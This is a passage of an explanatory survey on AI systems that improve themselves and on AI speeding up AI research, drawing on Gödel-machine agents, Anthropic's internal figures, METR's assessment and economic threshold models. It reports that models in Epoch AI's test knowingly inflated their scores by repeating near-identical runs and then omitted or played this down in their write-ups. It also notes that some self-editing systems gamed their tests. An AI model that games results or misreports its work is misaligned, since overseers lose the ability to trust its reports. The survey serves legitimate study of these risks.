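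In the most informative experiment, hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced agents for grading mathematics. They did this well, and in a further comparison, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes the edits. During the earlier runs, hyperagents had added a lasting memory and a way to track performance over time, both useful for any task.

Hyperagents provides the strongest evidence here of a system getting better at improving itself, because the skill that carried over was skill at making improvements. But the model's weights didn't change, and people supplied the tasks and the scoring. In the main experiments, people also wrote the rule for choosing which existing versions to modify next. According to the paper, the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

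Other evidence also suggests that agents are unreliable designers when they work alone. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) had agents develop other agents and found that the results rarely matched harnesses built by people. In three attempts, GPT-5.4 produced agents that scored 16.8%, 50.0% and 6.8% on SWE-bench tasks. An archive makes such erratic work usable, because a program that has saved the 50.0% agent can still use it when other attempts score worse.

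### Choosing changes without task scores

All these programs spend much of their time testing the new versions they produce. Ren, Rong and colleagues asked in November whether a coding agent could improve without those tests (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026). Schmidhuber, who once required a proof for every change, is a co-author.

The ELITE system begins each round by reading the agent's current code and proposing seven changes. It applies each change to a separate copy of that code. Simple scripts then check that each version compiles, loads and keeps the parts an agent needs. The model reads the versions that pass, works out which ideas are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the current one if it passes a slightly stricter set of checks. No programming task or benchmark score influences any of these choices.

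Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two older programs, with all three using the same model and starting harness. The older programs selected their agents using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and the table gives every final agent's score on those same tasks. The search did not use the other two benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time to evolve |
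|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours |

ELITE nearly matched the older programs on SWE-bench Pro, which they had practised on, and did clearly better on other tasks. The older programs gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing elsewhere. The contrast was weaker with a second model. With that model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 points on Polyglot and both older programs gained 6 on SWE-bench Verified, but ELITE still gained more on each benchmark. Repeated selection on one set of tasks seems to produce an agent partly suited to that set.

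ELITE still needs a verifier, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. When Ren and colleagues removed the scripts that check whether a new version works, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly below its starting score, and scores on the other benchmarks fell much further. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven experimental versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh scored 3.3%. ELITE also relies on the model to judge which ideas fit together, which is partly a form of verification, and nobody has shown how many more rounds that judgement would stay reliable for.

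Gains levelled off in the same run. The first accepted agent raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted agents raised it only to 86.7%, with two drops along the way, and the agent didn't change in the other five of the ten rounds. If ELITE had become much better at improving itself, one might expect larger gains in the later rounds. Scores become harder to raise as they approach 100%, but there was still some room for improvement, since a variant that chose its changes by testing them reached 91.7% on the same tasks.

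### Loops that work on training code and algorithms

The systems described so far mostly edit harnesses, but AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar method to algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each result, and the better programs go into a database that supplies starting points for further changes. People provide the evaluator, and the method works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

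Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this is a small case of a system speeding up the production of its own successor. But shortening a Gemini model's training time doesn't by itself make the model better at finding further savings.

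Karpathy's AutoResearch, with its five-minute training runs, is narrower still. Because it keeps only changes that immediately lower the small model's error, it can't follow a series of changes that makes results worse before making them better, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did twice. The five-minute limit also favors changes that help early in training, some of which may make no difference by the end of a longer run. A change that helps only after a week of training would look useless. The agent never changes, so it gets no better at finding improvements.

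### What these systems leave fixed

None of the Gödel machines that researchers have run changes its model's weights. The program can make better use of the model's abilities, but it can't add ones the model lacks. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper says that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training script too, but that this was left out because training a large model takes so much computing.

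*RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a trained predictor that estimates how a proposed action will turn out. The system can retrain this predictor as results come in. In code repair, the predictor ranks four proposed fixes and the system runs only the best one. This raised the success rate from 26.3% to 29.2%, and retraining the predictor raised it to 31.2%, while the model that wrote the fixes stayed the same. In some other applications, the system also updates the part that chooses the actions. On a laboratory-planning task, scores rose from 21.8% to 46.0% over five successive versions. These steps are modest compared with training a new frontier model, but they show a loop that keeps changes to trained numbers as well as to code.

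Even there, people fix the goal, the scoring and the rules for accepting a new version before each run begins. The other systems similarly depend on a fixed verifier. This is sensible because a program that could edit its own tests could pass them by making them easier. But a fixed test also limits what the loop can discover, because it covers only what somebody thought to measure. Some variants of these systems have raised their scores without doing the task any better.

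A fixed test can also stop distinguishing better programs from worse ones. The top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail the same 51, according to *Coding Agents Have Converged*, so only 164 tasks distinguish them. A program that uses such a score to select its successors has less information to select by as it improves, and somebody has to supply a harder test before it can usefully continue.

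Some gains carry over to other models and benchmarks much better than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench harness was even more useful with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. Its best Polyglot harness, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised the same Claude model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three tasks in 225. Of Liu and colleagues' Polyglot agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine's improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's fell to 13.3%. Some edits probably fix general faults in a harness, while others make up for one model's weaknesses or suit one kind of task, and a program can't distinguish between them using only its own test score.

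## How much of the work of building AI do AI systems already do?

The Gödel machines improve an agent without changing its model. AI companies replace the model itself, which involves gathering data, writing and debugging training code, keeping thousands of chips running, thinking of experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty such tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Most published measurements cover only a few of these tasks.

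### Code

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges, more than 80% by May 2026, had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a harness that turns Claude into a coding agent. Engineers' output grew too. The number of lines merged per engineer per day had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which isn't quite the same, because output had begun to climb in 2025.)

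Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did before agents existed, though the two figures together seem to imply it. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, and Claude wrote exactly 80% of the 800, the other 160 would seem to be handwritten. But one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Anthropic explains that its method of crediting code to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and that the code not credited to Claude includes files that other programs generate automatically. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they count scripts and experimental code.

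Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write the fixes. Presumably nobody would have spent four years on that, so the work shouldn't count as four years of progress towards the next model.

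Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on code and an agent makes that half eight times faster, the week's work takes 22.5 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's figure (Kwa 2026). All the economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line of code was still as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree.

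Anthropic's staff think they gain more than that. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the answer would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely. METR (2026) had also found an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

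Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code finishes a job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judges the results and the mix of jobs changes over time, so small changes mean little, but 50 points is a large change. In one of these jobs, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training runs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. A system that coded itself would have to make repairs like this one, though here a person had noticed the problem and decided that it needed fixing.

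### Experiments with a goal that people chose

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as in Karpathy's AutoResearch. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

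The speedup depends on how wasteful the original code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Code that a company already uses to train its best models has probably had most of the waste removed. For example, AlphaEvolve's improvement to one such piece of code cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%. The comparisons with older models and with a person are more informative, since the models and the person all started from the same code.

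In another Anthropic project, published in April 2026, the agents designed their own experiments on a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may need to know this to supervise models more capable than themselves. Each method is measured by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% with only the weak model's supervision has recovered half of the gap.

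Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents had roughly ten times as long, since two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours a week, but few laboratories would object to paying $18,000 for the improvement.

The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. That is a serious limitation, because a laboratory needs methods that work on its next model. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and an 800-hour search against one set of rules has many chances to find a method that works only under those rules. Similarly, some of the coding agents that rewrote their own harnesses improved a lot on the tasks they had practised on but little on others.

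### Choosing the next step

Researchers also have to decide what to try next when nobody has set a clear goal. To test how well models do this, Anthropic searched records of its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step suggested by Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

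Anthropic chose these moments knowing that the researcher had gone wrong, so the researcher's choice was unusually easy to beat. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time.

Whether a laboratory should let the model decide depends on how often its researchers go wrong. If they go wrong in a share *p* of their decisions, the model has the better suggestion in a share 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of all decisions. This exceeds one half only if *p* is above about 0.68, which means going wrong in more than two decisions out of three. A model that usually has the worse idea can still help as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise when its idea is better. The rise from 51% to 64% is more encouraging for Anthropic's case, because both models were tested on the same moments.

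### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic chose which of these figures to publish, and Tom's Hardware notes that it did so days after filing to go public. METR could look more widely. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR had restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

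METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

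Data on unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. They make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the change since then look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

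METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and nobody can check it by observing the same company in the same year without AI.

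Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose which conclusions depended on the missing material. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

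Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined a much smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

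### Research without people

METR's estimate is for a company where people and AI work together. Three other groups tested how well AI does when it has to come up with the ideas as well as do the work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique. Epoch AI chose a recent method that people had devised, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Each model had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

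On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its technique made training much slower, and with equal running time, the part of the technique that followed the rules achieved only 15% of the gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and took advantage of the random differences between them. Suppose a useless change leaves a model's average score at 60, with a standard deviation of one point from chance. The best of ten runs will then score about 61.5 on average, which looks like a modest improvement. The models' recorded reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

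Two newer models probably had the human method in their training data, so they had less to invent, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly, so coming up with the idea was evidently only part of the difficulty.

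Salvaggio's complaint about agents as researchers draws on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), which tested agents on questions that can't be scored automatically. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Agents received each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They managed the engineering, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

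Two papers are a small sample, and the authors might have favoured answers that resembled their own, but the test covers something that an automatic score can't. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks of AI research contain only narrow, easily verified tasks, so high scores on them are a poor guide to whether agents can do the rest of the research.

Agents did much better in the third test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the skill of planning experiments from that of coding them. A "researcher", either a person or a model, described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A "coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. For each task, the researcher had 40 hours of computing on one chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

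Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. The main measure was how much computing the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and it cost about a thirtieth as much.

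The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models seem to have become much faster at reaching good results. The quality of the best models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

### How all these results can be true

The tests asked for different things and compared the models with different human work:

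| Test | What the AI had to do | What it competed with | What decided the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training code | Make a given program faster | A skilled person working for 4–8 hours | A timer and correctness checks | 52 times faster, against 4 |
| Anthropic: weak supervision | Find a method for a given problem | Two researchers working for a week | Scoring rules that people wrote | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
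| Jaffe and Sherburn | Plan and interpret experiments | The best of two or more experts | A score on hidden test data | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training technique | A successful published method | Benchmark scores, which people then checked | 15% of its gain at best |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer a paper's central question | The paper | The paper's authors | Both rejected |

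Newer models don't explain the difference between the results of Epoch AI's test and TasteVal, because Fable 5.1 was included in both. On seven of the TasteVal tasks, it was about 1.7 times as efficient as the experts, but the estimate is uncertain enough that it might have been no better than them. In Epoch AI's test, it couldn't rebuild a method it apparently already knew.

The kind of feedback probably explains more. In TasteVal, a model finds out soon after each experiment whether its score went up, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify. They also gave the model its problem, although they count choosing a problem as part of good research judgement. Epoch AI's test also had scores, but the model had to find an idea that beat a strong method, and small adjustments that each raise the score a little may never lead to such an idea. Kirgis and colleagues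 removed the automatic score, so an agent had to judge for itself whether its answer was good.

Epoch AI's test compared models with published methods, and most research ideas fail before publication. If ten research teams each spend a month on a problem and one succeeds, that team's paper becomes the standard. A model that fails to match it in one attempt may be no worse than the other nine teams. The test therefore shows that these models couldn't reliably produce a notable discovery, but not that they were worse than an ordinary researcher with the same time and computing. TasteVal is better evidence on that narrower question because it gave people and models the same budget.

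All of this is consistent with METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic can supply whatever the agents lack. A researcher might spend two days choosing an idea and 18 days coding, running and debugging it. If agents do the 18 days' work in eight, the project takes ten days instead of 20, even if the agents contribute no ideas. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, which suit the models best.

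The gains tend to shrink as the measurement gets closer to a finished model. Claude made one small program 52 times faster, engineers merged eight times as much code, staff thought they produced four times as much, and the models improved about twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods. A finished model also depends on steps that agents haven't sped up as much, such as long training runs. Whether the doubled pace will lead to an even faster one depends partly on how much of that work remains.

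### What people still do

At least four kinds of work still fall largely to people:

- People set the directions. They chose the problem in every test above, including the one in which Anthropic's agents designed all the experiments. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas than they can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. Models are worse at this kind of choice. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.
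- People judge the results. Owen and Bye had to check every result in Epoch AI's test because the write-ups were misleading, and they point out that this reduces the value of using AI for research. Anthropic likewise counts knowing which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach, among the things people still do better.
- People review code, though they no longer do it alone. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. When the company applied this reviewer to past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. The other two-thirds would have got through, unless a person or another check caught them.
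- People approve releases. They decide what goes into use in nearly all the self-improving systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed. This may also be the easiest of the four jobs for people to keep, since a company makes far fewer releases than code changes. But whoever approves a release has to rely on test results and summaries, and AI systems increasingly help to produce both.

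## Would AI that speeds up AI research keep accelerating?

If METR is right, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. This could be a one-time shift to a faster but steady pace, or the start of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Economists can say fairly precisely what would distinguish the two, but they lack most of the data needed to tell which is happening.

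### The loop and its threshold

Cunningham and colleagues built their model around two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If a new technique halves the computing power needed, *A* doubles. For a model on a par with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, *A* rose about 700-fold by 2026. Capability, *C*, is how able the trained model is, and it depends on *A* and on how much computing power is used in training.

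A gain in *A* affects later gains in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, because researchers can build on earlier ideas but have also used up some of the easy ones. It also produces a more capable model, which can help with the research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. With the number of people and the amount of computing held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if:

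(elasticity of new improvements to *A*) + (elasticity of new improvements to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1

"New improvements" means the amount added to *A* in, say, a month. The threshold is 1 because *A* can double at regular intervals only if the monthly amount doubles each time *A* does. If the monthly amount grows by less than that, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last.

In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows. If the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, the next three take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months, and the eleventh takes four years.

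If the laboratory's models become better researchers and the middle elasticity rises from 0.5 to 1, the total becomes 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2. After a first doubling in 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months, and the eleventh takes three months. If the elasticities stayed at these values forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years.

They would change, though. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and is then held back by the rest. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broader ones.

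### Is AI research above the threshold?

To compare the condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort (people and computing) both triple each year, and estimated that tripling *A* raises a model's score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

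The observed productivity gain was about 9% per point, which compounds to fourfold over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

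All of these numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain comes from a survey that almost certainly overstates it, and it measures what people produce, which is only part of research effort. The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but a more recent one, which covers every stage of building a model, is tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises.

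Two of the nine economists later called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper came out in September, seven weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled, so the calibration doesn't account for that finding.

### When only part of the work gets faster

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job less than people expect. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

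Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight, so with the other 20 the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the agents finished their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than five times faster.

This limit holds only while the agents' share of the work stays the same. In the example, the 20 days of work that agents don't do now make up 71% of the project, which gives the laboratory a strong reason to automate them. If agents take over 15 of those days, the limit rises from five times to 20 times.

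The mix of work can change too. Kwa used this in July 2026 to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies about its researchers. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. With infinitely fast coding, they could spend all their time on the other half of the job. They would finish twice as much research and need only twice as much code. They produced eight times as much code, so the amount needed per piece of research can't be fixed, unless much of the new code is worthless.

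Kwa instead used a standard formula in which output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. This figure stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 over the range Kwa finds plausible for how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. Assumptions about the code matter more. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, output is 2.3 to 2.7 times as high. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the gain is about two times. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

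A laboratory whose researchers get 2.8 times as much done progresses less than 2.8 times as fast, because its experiments also need chips. Using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for slightly more than computing, Kwa estimated an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to get 3.5 times as much done.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who didn't work on its report about Anthropic, did a similar calculation in the other direction. Cotra explains that models also improve through more computing for training. If that computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that,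 or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to its inputs, but if 12 is correct, a twelvefold gain at 15% a point would take about 17 points of progress. Anthropic's version of the index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, up from 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. If its points are similar in size to Epoch AI's, the average gain per point since early 2025 is still too small for self-sustaining acceleration. But what happens next depends on the latest points, which may well be worth more than the average.

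### Can thinking replace computing power?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no new chips could have them think harder about each experiment. They might then choose better experiments, or learn from small ones what would otherwise take a large one. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. If it is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

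Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number at 2.58 from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could easily substitute one for the other.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of units of computing. Researchers often need to test an idea on a model close in size to the best ones, and those models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halves while the amount needed for the largest models grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The companies kept paying for experiments as the price rose, which suggests that more thinking couldn't replace them. This time the estimate was −0.10. The theory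 doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates describe the same purchases but point in opposite directions, because companies moved towards raw computing as it got cheaper but stuck with experiments as they got more expensive. If the high estimate is right, better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the low one is right, it could do so only if ideas were so easy to find that human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

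Their data can't settle the question. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The exact fraction matters little, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that thinking can replace some computing. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same results. But those experiments were small, and a laboratory may still need large ones to find out whether a technique works at full scale.

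Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's finding rules out the strictest views of this bottleneck, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the objection. Davidson sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

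Even the first part of that argument depends on how much computing was available to the extra labour. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy them more computing as well. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.8, while tripling both labour and computing triples it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for the extra computing cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. This doesn't directly conflict with METR's published conclusion that computing doesn't explain the acceleration, because METR was referring to computing for training. If Tadepalli is right, a good part of the faster pace depended on buying more chips, and it would be a mistake to treat that part as self-sustaining.

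Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is probably the best-informed opinion available, but outsiders can't examine the reasons for it because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Some algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help at all. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training computing multiplied by whichever is smaller, computing or *A*. With computing at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the laboratory gets more computing, so even a million brilliant AI researchers could produce techniques that nobody had enough computing to use.

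### When the easy gains run out

Even without bottlenecks, the agents may run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and a robot can reach 60 of them. In its first hour, it picks 90% of those, or 54 apples. In its second hour, it picks 90% of the remaining six, or about five. The robot looks as good as a team of people at first, but a second hour, or a second robot, adds little. A taller robot that can reach 80 apples then brings another burst of picking. AI research progresses in similar jumps, one for each new generation of models, and in between people do the work that the models can't yet do.

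AI research would keep accelerating if each generation of AI, without human help, improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. That depends on how many good ideas are just beyond the current generation's ability. If there are many, each gain in ability makes a larger one possible. If the next good idea is far beyond its ability, the AI stops improving.

A public competition to train a small model as quickly as possible gives some idea of the difference between low apples, the improvements that are easy to find, and high ones, which are harder. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new method of adjusting the weights called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two of the improvements that AI systems helped to find cut it by about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty collected these examples by April 2026, and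 AI models have become much better at research since then, so they can presumably find harder improvements now. The examples are therefore better evidence for the general shape of the apple model than for the limits of what AI agents can find today.

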